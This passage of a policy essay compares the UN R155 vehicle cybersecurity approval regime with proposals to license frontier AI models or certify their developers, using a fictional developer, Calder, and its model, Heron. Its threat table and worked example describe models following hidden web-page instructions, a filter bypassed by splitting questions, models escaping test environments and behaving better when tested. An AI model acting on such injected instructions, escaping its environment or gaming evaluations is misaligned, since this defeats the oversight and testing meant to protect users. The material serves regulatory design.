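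Breier and Hou found that this type of attack can receive any of the four ratings, depending on what the analyst assumes about the attacker's knowledge and access. Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022), in *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, also reported trouble getting consistent ratings after a few months of using the standard at a parts maker.

Breier and Hou propose a stricter rule for serious cases. Until the carmaker has evidence that a component resists an attack, it would have to rate the attack as if the component had no special resistance and the method were already public. A description of the defence would not count as evidence. This seems right, because a rating of very low is otherwise an untested claim that the defence works. Breier and Hou have not yet measured whether their rule would make independent teams agree more often. A certifier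 of frontier models could apply the same principle to safeguards against misuse.

#### Completeness

A TARA can only rate threats that somebody has thought of. Jing, Cai and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 automotive security experts for *Revisiting Automotive Attack Surfaces* and concluded that the threat lists in existing regulations were unsatisfactory. They then built a larger list and a program that combines individual weaknesses into longer attacks. When they applied it to five real vehicles, they found and carried out attacks through routes that earlier research had missed, including the car's web browser and the manufacturer's official phone app.

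Language models can also help. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses them to work out attack paths from a description of the car's components. In four commercial projects, it found 11 attack paths that worked in tests and the companies then fixed. It also found more novel attacks than human experts did. Some gaps in manual TARAs therefore come from limited time and imagination, and carmakers can reduce them. But neither program can show that a list of threats is complete.

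#### Abstraction

The standard does not specify how detailed a TARA must be. An assessment of the whole car may treat the braking controller as a single unit and miss the debugging port inside it. Assessing every component takes far more work, and much of the necessary information belongs to suppliers. Grimm and colleagues write that carmakers and suppliers usually share as little as possible, because a TARA shows how the product could be attacked, and that they have no common format for exchanging the results.

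The end of the process is also vague. Medam and Quinelato (2026) point out in *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* that a TARA ends with goals, and the standard does not require engineers to trace each goal to a particular rule on a particular device. They tried this on paper for a car factory's network, and their 23 rules covered 11 of the 13 goals that network access rules could have served. Even when the list of goals is sensible, an auditor should therefore ask which part of the product enforces each one.

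#### Keeping the analysis current

R155 requires carmakers to keep the risk assessment up to date, but ISO/SAE 21434 gives little guidance on how to do so. Grimm and colleagues, who drew on work with at least seven automotive companies, point out that the standard mentions updating threat scenarios during event evaluation only in a side note. It does not explain when to revise the attack paths, impact ratings and feasibility ratings, or what information the revision needs. They propose a permanent process that links every new vulnerability, incident and software update to the parts of the TARA it affects.

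The braking example needed one revised score, but a carmaker has many controllers in many models, with different suppliers and software versions, and a single published tool may affect hundreds of attack paths. Yang and colleagues say most of this work is manual and depends on scarce specialists. Automation should reduce the work of revising ratings, but someone still has to check whether the new ones are right.

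### The two premises of the method

A TARA covers only harm caused by an attacker. It rates an attack's feasibility by the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment the attack requires, so it cannot score harm that a product causes in ordinary use. Carmakers handle such cases under separate safety standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even when nothing has broken.

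A TARA also requires engineers to know what the item is supposed to do. Before they start, they must describe its functions, boundary, preliminary architecture and surroundings, as Ebrahimi and colleagues explain. This is feasible for a braking controller, whose makers can specify how it should respond to the pedal.

The standard's method would suit some risks from AI models, although it was not written for them. The theft of a frontier model's weights, for example, involves an attacker, an asset and a path that engineers can rate. The method does not suit unexpected model behavior, which involves no attacker and no such path.

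## The case for approving each frontier model before release

Some legislators and researchers want governments to treat a frontier model roughly as the EU treats a new type of car. The developer would have to convince an authority that the model is acceptably safe before releasing it. The idea has had industry support. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the company favoured risk assessments before release as part of licensing. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, collected this and similar statements and developed the idea into a detailed procedure.

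### Why approve before release

In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, sold a new liquid form of a common drug for throat infections. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a chemical found in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people before inspectors could collect what was left. In 1938 Congress required drug companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

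Salvador compares AI developers with drug companies before that law, because American developers were not required to test their models before release in 2024. A toxicity test would have prevented the deaths in 1937, but the company had no duty to run one. The comparison works well for dangers that a known test can detect, such as a model that gives clear instructions for making a pathogen, but less well for dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

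Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen allied groups wrote to Senate leaders that the public and lawmakers had no meaningful insight into what the models can do, and that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. A developer that chooses what to publish has a reason to leave out bad results. Requiring approval gives it a reason to disclose them if the regulator can refuse approval because information is missing, as under R155.

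Some of the possible harm would also be permanent. If a foreign government copies a model's weights, or a model helps someone spread a disease, no recall or fine can undo the damage. Salvador points out that developers receive most of the rewards from frontier models, while the risks fall on whole populations. The threat of lawsuits does not fully correct this imbalance, because a company cannot pay for more damage than its assets cover.

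There are few enough frontier models for an authority to examine each one closely. In 2024 the most capable models already cost more than $100 million to train, which few companies could afford. The authority might receive a few dozen applications a year and could study each one as closely as RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, studied Tesla's driver assistance system. RDW took eighteen months, and a frontier model may be out of date by then, so the authority would have to work much faster.

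Finally, a rich company can absorb a fine, but it cannot sell a model that the authority has refused to approve. Requiring approval also changes how competition affects testing. Salvador cites a 2024 *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to hurry through tests to meet a launch date. Under voluntary rules, a company that tests for another month loses a month to its rivals. If every company needs approval, rushing tests risks a refusal and a longer delay.

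A government could instead let developers release models freely and order dangerous ones off the market. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used a similar power in early 2024, when it grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft until they passed inspection. Salvador argues that a regulator able to recall any model already controls which models reach the market, so it is in effect an approval regulator. An important practical difference is that approval puts the burden of proof on the developer instead of the regulator.

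### Salvador's plan

Salvador's plan is modeled on the FAA's procedure for certifying new types of aircraft. It relies partly on the FAA's safety record. American commercial aviation had suffered only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure leaves out the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people aboard a type of aircraft the FAA had certified. The record is still very good, but it does not show that certification catches every fatal design.

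In the plan, a hypothetical Federal AI Administration certifies the model itself, not the products that companies build with it. A developer needs certification if it intends to use more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train the model, including fine-tuning. The threshold is flexible, and the agency can examine a smaller model if its design is unusual.

#### Permission to train

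The developer must get approval twice, once before training and once before release. R155 has no equivalent of the first approval, since a carmaker does not need permission to start designing a car. Salvador justifies the first approval by the risk of theft, because someone can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, whether or not the developer ever releases the model.

The application for a Training Authorization has five parts:

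- the model's design, its training data and how the developer plans to deploy it
- a timetable for training, with the amount of computation in each stage
- predictions of what the model will be able to do at various points in training
- safety measures during training
- the security of the data centres and of anywhere else the developer will keep the weights

A board of independent experts and agency officials checks the application, and would probably spend most of its effort on the predictions. Developers can base these on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs. A simple one has this form:

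L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and C is the amount of computation. The developer estimates the constants E, A and α from smaller runs. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computation removes about 11% of the loss above E.

A model's skills do not always grow smoothly as its loss falls smoothly. Some researchers have found that abilities such as solving hard mathematics problems appear suddenly as models grow, although others attribute the jumps to the measurement method. Salvador accepts that existing methods can turn a predicted loss into predicted capabilities but may miss new ones. The plan therefore has the developer test saved copies of the model throughout training and compare the results with the predictions.

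The developer has good reason to predict the model's capabilities accurately. If it overestimates them, it has to pay for safety and security measures it does not need. If it underestimates them, the agency may pause training.

#### Permission to release

During training, the agency writes a list of requirements for the model, called the certification basis, and the developer plans at least one experiment for each requirement. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the agency checks the results. If the model meets every requirement, the agency issues a deployment card that sets the legal conditions of release, along with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

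#### The difficulties Salvador admits

Salvador lists five difficulties. A developer might evade the procedure, for example by secretly using an uncertified model internally. It is hard to write a list of requirements that covers everything a safe model needs, and hard to design a reliable experiment for each requirement. A threshold based on computation may not separate dangerous models from harmless ones. The procedure may also slow American companies down, or cost more than small ones can afford.

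The threshold is already hard to defend because developers keep finding ways to make smaller models more capable. Salvador notes that the best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (weights), and that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it. A developer could therefore reach the frontier without crossing a fixed threshold. This problem is serious but manageable, since an agency could lower the threshold or add capability tests.

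A more fundamental problem is that the agency would have neither a complete list of requirements nor reliable experiments, so it could certify only that the model had passed the available tests. Salvador treats both gaps as urgent research problems and suggests that the regime could start with approval before release and add approval before training later.

### R155 rewritten for a frontier model

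R155 divides the burden differently by requiring an assessment of the company as well as the product. No official proposal applies it to AI models clause by clause, so the version below is original. It sets out what each of the regulation's main duties would require of an AI developer. Numbers in brackets refer to R155 paragraphs.

Suppose a company called Calder has trained a model called Heron. Calder wants to offer Heron to the public as a hosted chat service and to let businesses connect it to their own software, where the model could browse the web and run commands.

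#### The developer's certificate (7.2)

Before applying for Heron's approval, Calder needs a certificate for its safety management. To get it, Calder gives the authority its written procedures for choosing which risks to test, protecting the weights, handling incidents and stopping a release, and signs a declaration that it follows them. Because Calder rents data centres and buys training data from contractors, it must also show how its contracts deal with the risks this creates (7.2.2.5).

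The auditors interview staff, read the records of earlier releases, and find that managers have twice released an update before the safety team had finished testing it. Calder fails the audit, as a carmaker that routinely bypassed its procedures should. Calder then gives its head of safety the power to block a release, and passes three months later.

Parts of such a system already exist. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. But no American developer yet needs a certificate of this kind before releasing a model.

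#### The model type

The application must define exactly what the authority is approving. Certain features define a vehicle type, and the natural equivalents for Heron are its name, its weights and the ways it can receive information and act.

Calder therefore gives the authority a description of how it built Heron, a list of the tools Heron can use, and a cryptographic hash of the weights, which is a short code calculated from the files that store them. Changing even one weight changes the code, so an inspector can later check whether Calder is running the approved model.

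Salvador would certify the model alone, though the developer would have to describe where it plans to deploy the model. R155's definition of a vehicle type includes external interfaces, which suggests treating Heron the chat service and Heron the command-running agent as separate types, even if they share weights. Separate treatment seems better for safety because the agent can damage a customer's network directly, whereas a user of the chat service would have to carry out the harmful step.

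Many developers publish a description of each major new model and its test results, which would supply much of the material needed for approval. No authority has settled how much Heron could change before it became a new type.

#### The risk assessment and the minimum list (7.3.3 and Annex 5)

Calder must assess every threat on an official list and any other relevant risk it can identify. For an AI model, that list needs to cover more than the attacks and data losses in Annex 5. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, divides the risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Approval of a single model can cover misuse and malfunctions, but systemic risks such as mass job losses come from the industry as a whole, so no test of Heron could resolve them.

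A short version of the list might look like this. The entries are illustrative.

| Threat | Minimum defence | Check that an authority could repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | Strict limits on who can copy them and from where | Try to copy them with an ordinary employee's account |
| A user talks the model out of its refusals | Refusal training, with separate filters | Give specialists a fixed number of hours to obtain forbidden help |
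| A web page contains hidden instructions that the model follows | A person confirms sensitive actions | Plant such pages and count how often the model follows them |
| The model helps a beginner to make a pathogen | Filters, and checks on who may use it for advanced biology | Compare what beginners can plan with and without the model |
| The model exceeds its task, for example by breaking out of a test environment | Narrow permissions and live monitoring | Set tasks that tempt the model to break a rule |
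| The model behaves better when it detects a test | None of proven reliability | Compare test results with records of real use |

Calder can rate the theft of weights by the method carmakers use, because a thief needs time, skill and access. The last two threats on the list need no attacker, so Calder can only report how often the behavior occurs in tests and how much harm it might do.

Suppose Heron breaks no rules in 3,000 trial tasks. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. Calder can therefore be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. If customers give Heron a million tasks a day, a rate just below that limit would still mean almost 1,000 failures a day. The calculation is valid only if the trial tasks resemble the real ones, which the authority should question.

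Leading developers already assess several of these threats. Salvador cites policies from Anthropic and OpenAI that link a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. But the companies wrote those policies themselves and could choose what to include. A minimum list of threats would prevent a developer from leaving one out because it was inconvenient to measure.

#### The defences (7.3.4)

For each risk it has identified, Calder describes its defence and gives evidence that it works. Calder may depart from the official list if it explains why. Developers already use refusal training and filters, so the new requirement would be to justify them to an outsider.

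Calder has a filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology. Calder reports that the filter is very difficult to get past, because its own staff tried for a week and failed. The authority applies Breier and Hou's rule for car components and treats the attack as easy until Calder has better evidence. Calder hires outside specialists, who get past the filter in two days by splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. Calder then adds a second filter that examines whole conversations. It also limits the most advanced biology functions to research institutions it has verified.

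#### Testing and refusal (7.3.6, 5.1.2 and 5.1.3)

Calder must do enough testing of its own before it applies. It hands over all the results, including the bad ones. It also gives the authority's technical service access to the complete AI system that customers will use, and to a version of Heron without filters so that the testers can see what the model would do if the filters failed.

The technical service repeats only a sample of the tests, concentrating on the highest risks. It writes new questions, because Calder could have trained Heron to answer the old ones well. It also hides instructions in 200 web pages, and Heron follows them four times, although Calder had reported no failures.

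The authority refuses approval because Calder's tests did not show that the defence worked. Calder changes the agent so that a person must confirm any command that sends data outside the customer's network. It repeats its tests and applies again, and the authority approves both types. Calder loses six weeks of sales because of the refusal, which gives its managers a strong reason to test more thoroughly next time.

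Testing a sample of conditions is less reassuring for a model than for most parts of a car. If a car stops safely from 50 and from 100 kilometres an hour, it will probably stop safely from 75. A model may refuse a request and then comply when the user changes a few words. The technical service would therefore need to run many variations of each test.

Some governments test models before release, but the tests may not be ready for use in binding decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depended on methods that did not yet exist. An authority could still check the evidence developers have and refuse a model that clearly fails, but it should not describe a model that passes as safe in general.

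#### Monitoring and the yearly report (7.2.2.4 and 7.4.1)

After release, Calder would have to watch for attacks and failures while respecting its users' privacy. At least once a year, it would report to the authority on new kinds of misuse, serious incidents and whether its defences still work. The authority would check the report and could order Calder to improve its defences.

State laws already require developers to report some incidents, but a yearly report would be too slow for AI. Salvador estimated in 2024 that developers released a new generation of models every one to two years, and developers update their models more often than that. A yearly report might mainly describe a version of Heron that Calder had already replaced. The monthly reports that RDW required from Tesla are a better precedent.

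#### Changes, expiry and withdrawal (8.1, 6.7, 6.8 and 10.1)

Four months after release, Calder fine-tunes Heron to write better code. The training could also make Heron better at breaking into computers, so Calder sends the authority a description of the change and new test results. The authority decides whether the existing approval still applies. American developers have no general duty to wait for such a decision.

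Calder's own certificate would expire after three years under R155's limit, although one year would suit a fast-growing company better. If a check found that Calder had closed the team that handled incidents, the authority would have to withdraw the certificate and reconsider Heron's approval, as under R155, but it could leave that approval in place.

If the authority withdraws approval, Calder can switch Heron off for everyone within hours, because Heron is a hosted service. Hospitals and businesses that depend on Heron would all lose it at the same time, so the authority might set a later date for the shutdown. The authority could do much less if Calder had published the weights.

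### What the US government has done

The nearest thing to a withdrawal of approval happened in June 2026, although no law had set up an approval system. In April, Anthropic had announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a framework for voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under the section on these reviews.

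Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. A bipartisan group of House members asked the department to explain its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process, and warned that the decision could set an important precedent (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

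OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was ready two weeks later. The company had planned to release it to everyone, but at the government's request it released a limited preview on 26 June to a small group of partners, whose identities it shared with the government. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The general release was delayed by twelve days.

The Center for American Progress calls this a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to agree to the request. The group accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects mainly that the government decided in secret and without authority from Congress. It warns that a president could hold back one company's model and clear a competitor's for political or financial reasons.

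The GPT-5.6 case shows that the US government can delay the release of a frontier model, and that a delay need not last months. It offers little evidence on whether such a review makes a model safer, because the government did not publish the standards it applied. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret too. Carmakers, by contrast, can read R155 to learn in advance why an authority might refuse approval. In August, five Democratic senators asked for a public framework based on a statute in their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), and argued that clear standards would strengthen national security.

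### The bills before Congress

Congress had considered mandatory testing before these events. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have created a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The bill would have required developers of advanced AI to submit information and barred them from deploying their systems until they complied, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). It has not become law.

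Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. The two main bills that followed in December would leave stronger state laws in place.

#### The MONITOR Act

The MONITOR Act is the closest of the current bills to type approval. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that requires approval before an advanced model is released. They consider it, in effect, a legal basis for what the Trump administration already does.

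A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the regime, but would rely on independent verification organisations to assess the models. Like technical services under R155, these organisations would supply expertise that the authority lacks. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves, and called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

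#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Maloy said that developers should have to demonstrate careful preparation before their most powerful systems reach large numbers of users (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The three released the text as a discussion draft on 2 December, according to another release from Targeted News Service. They have not yet introduced it as a bill.

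The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including internal deployment. This would cover the months of internal use that approval at release would miss.

Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. R155 has no comparable rule, because a faster or smarter car does not help its maker design the next one the way a frontier model can.

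The Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. Carmakers also had about 18 months between R155's entry into force and its first compulsory use in the EU, but that delay mattered less because car designs stay on sale for years. Several generations of frontier models could appear in 18 months.

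As of 5 December 2026, neither proposal is close to becoming law. Bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when a new one begins in January 2027. Schiff would then have to reintroduce the MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors would have to introduce theirs in the new Congress. A third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would set no binding federal safety standards.

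## The case for certifying the developer instead of the model

An AI version of R155 could require only an equivalent of the manufacturer's certificate. An authority or a licensed auditor would examine how a developer finds and controls risk, and the developer could then release models without separate approval for each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the main reasons for regulating companies rather than models. They base their argument on American banking and drug law, so applying it to R155 is an inference.

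### Why the company and not the model

Any law on frontier models has to define which models it covers. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed that September, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Both models owed much of their ability to computation used while answering, which a threshold on training computation does not count.

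Training computation is also hard to count. Developers generate artificial training data with other models, restart runs that crash and try techniques that fail, and a law would have to say whether to include the computation used for each. A law could apply to models with dangerous capabilities instead, but then a developer could escape regulation by not looking for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather cover any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. That group changes more slowly than the models do, and officials without technical training can keep track of it.

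Approving models one at a time also misses much of what can go wrong inside a company. If a developer discovered a far cheaper way to train powerful models, inspecting its models would not stop a foreign government from stealing the method. A developer might also use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, guard its own network or train the next model. If that model had goals its developer did not intend, it could pass faults on to everything built with it. The Cato Institute refers to recent incidents in which models used internally escaped their developers' test environments.

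The comparison with banks explains why Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer that regulators supervise the company. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve the drug itself. A bank's products can become unsafe overnight if the bank's controls fail. An AI service is more like a bank's product, because its safety depends on filters, monitoring and staff, all of which can change after a test. They write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se." Cars that receive software updates are in between, which is a good reason for R155 to examine both the company and the vehicle.

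Under their scheme, a developer would report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its models, and on any major decision likely to increase capabilities or risk substantially. This makes drawing lines easier because nobody would have to decide whether fine-tuning had turned one model into another, though someone would still have to judge which decisions are major.

A company might try to stay below the spending limit by splitting itself into several firms. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and with so few frontier developers the split would be obvious. A more serious problem is that if dangerous capabilities become cheap to develop, small companies far below the limit could build models that help people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer to this, although they think the largest developers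 would still need special rules.

They also leave open how strict the rules should be. Their options range from publishing information to the licences and constant inspections that nuclear power plants face.

### How to audit a whole developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), to which Ball and Ramakrishnan both contributed, describes what a thorough audit of a developer would involve. Outside auditors would use confidential information to check the developer's claims about safety and security, and would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

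The auditors would look at software, computing hardware and management together, because one sound component can make the whole seem sound when it isn't. For example, Calder, the fictional developer of the Heron model, might test Heron thoroughly but let any engineer copy its weights, which auditors would miss if they reviewed only the tests.

Auditors would therefore need access to the models' internals, the training process, management records and staff. They would also need to see how the company allocates its computing power, which could reveal an undisclosed training run. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. An AI system could also summarise material that no outsider may see, but the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

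Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information and a broader view of the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
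- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

Even the audit the paper recommends for leading developers could therefore miss a determined deception. The CSMS certificate has no such levels, so it does not show how deeply the auditors looked.

An audit of an AI developer can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding and cancel the finding automatically when a condition no longer held. Auditors would review management and safety culture periodically, and again after a major release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the deployed systems for changes between reviews. This approach suits AI much better than a certificate that can last three years.

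### What current and proposed laws require

No AI law yet requires a developer to hold a certificate like the CSMS certificate that R155 requires of a carmaker. The EU and three American states do regulate frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would add licensed auditors. The table compares the main requirements of these laws and the bill with those of the CSMS certificate.

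| Rules | Who is covered | Main documents | Who checks, and how often | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R155, CSMS certificate | Any maker seeking approval of a vehicle type | Processes for managing cyber risk over the vehicle's life | Approval authority or technical service, at least every three years | No new approvals; doubt over existing ones |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Company framework; report on each model | Developer reviews its framework yearly; European Commission can investigate | Fine of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal of a model from the market |
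| California | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Published framework; report on each new model | Developer, yearly | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | As in California | As in California, plus ownership details | Developer, yearly | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | As in California | As in New York | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
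| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Published framework; report on each new model | Independent auditor yearly; for the largest developers, also a licensed verifier at least every six months | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders |

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the Act defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission can change the thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve.

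Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow it must satisfy the Commission in another way. The Code's safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. Under this chapter, the developer writes a framework that states which risks it will accept, how it will measure them and who is responsible for them. It must reassess the framework at least once a year.

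The developer also reports on each model to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time of release, and must explain in the report why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must consider the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators.

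The Code thus has a counterpart to each part of R155, but the developer does not need the AI Office's approval for either document, so it can release a doubtful model first and argue with the Commission afterwards. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules by demanding information, evaluating a model itself or through experts, and requiring the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

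#### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. All three require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework covers the security of the weights, internal management, and decisions about release and internal use (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). The laws specify what the framework must discuss but not how safe the models must be.

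One advantage of the three laws over approval at release is that they cover a developer's internal use of its models. In Illinois, a large developer must regularly send the state's emergency management agency a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit of compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). These audits are the closest American equivalent of a CSMS audit, but the state does not license the auditors, and a bad audit result does not stop a developer from releasing models.

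The fines are also small relative to the companies' revenue. The highest fine for one violation in New York or Illinois is $3 million, which a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion takes in about every half hour. The EU's 3% fine would cost the same company $1.5 billion. A carmaker that fails its CSMS audit can't get new types of car approved, which could cost it more than any of these fines.

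#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it requires these developers to publish a report on each new model. Two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending over three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, and a very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

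The bill only partly follows Ball and Ramakrishnan's recommendation, because it would cover a company only after the company had trained a model above the computing threshold. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it, so a company that reached the frontier with less computation would fall outside all three tiers, no matter how much it spent.

A large developer would hire an auditor each year to check that it follows its own framework. A very large one would also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The Future of Privacy Forum says an earlier draft would have required all large developers to hire licensed verifiers.

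The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say how it will correct any problems. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether the response is adequate. If a new capability later invalidated a favourable finding, the verifier would have to report this within a week.

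The verifier would accept safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, such as the risk of an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. R155 has no such standard. The standard is definite but difficult to apply, because a verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of an epidemic, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

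A bad report would not in itself stop a release. The bill would fine a very large developer for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or misleading the department. When corrections become mandatory would be set by later regulations. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model under the bill only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension would last up to 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

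The bill would require a large developer to hold a current registration, similar to a licence, to develop, release or operate a frontier model. A developer without one would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. The registration would list only contact details and owners, so it would not show whether the company manages risk well.

The July text would also have barred states from adding their own duties in this area. Trahan's December revision would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues.

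Congress could instead create a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one. A developer could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American securities firms.

### Sound processes and an unsafe product

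The main objection to certifying only the developer is that a well-run company can still make an unsafe product. Calder passed its audit, but the technical service then found that the Heron agent obeyed instructions hidden in web pages, which Calder's own tests had missed. An audit alone would have confirmed that Calder had a testing process and kept good records, but it would probably have missed these failures because nobody outside Calder would have tested Heron.

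An auditor who only checks whether a developer follows its own framework can miss even more. Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years. A developer could relax its framework, follow the new version and pass. The Illinois audit has this weakness because it checks compliance rather than whether the safeguards are adequate.

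The FRONTIER Act's supporters have a partial answer. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, values the bill because its verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework is adequate if followed. Fathom, another supporter, points out that the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice. Under the July text, a verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the failure, recommended an adequate correction and been ignored, which gives it a good reason to report problems. But the government would often learn that a verifier was careless only after a model had caused harm. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over such harm, so their main risk would be losing the licence.

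Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasoning suggests the more general reply that approving the model does not guarantee a safe product either. Heron could pass every test, and Calder could switch off a filter the next day. A company audit can also include tests of models, as Brundage and colleagues intend. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a developer should have to wait for an official decision before each release.

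### What is lost without approval of the product

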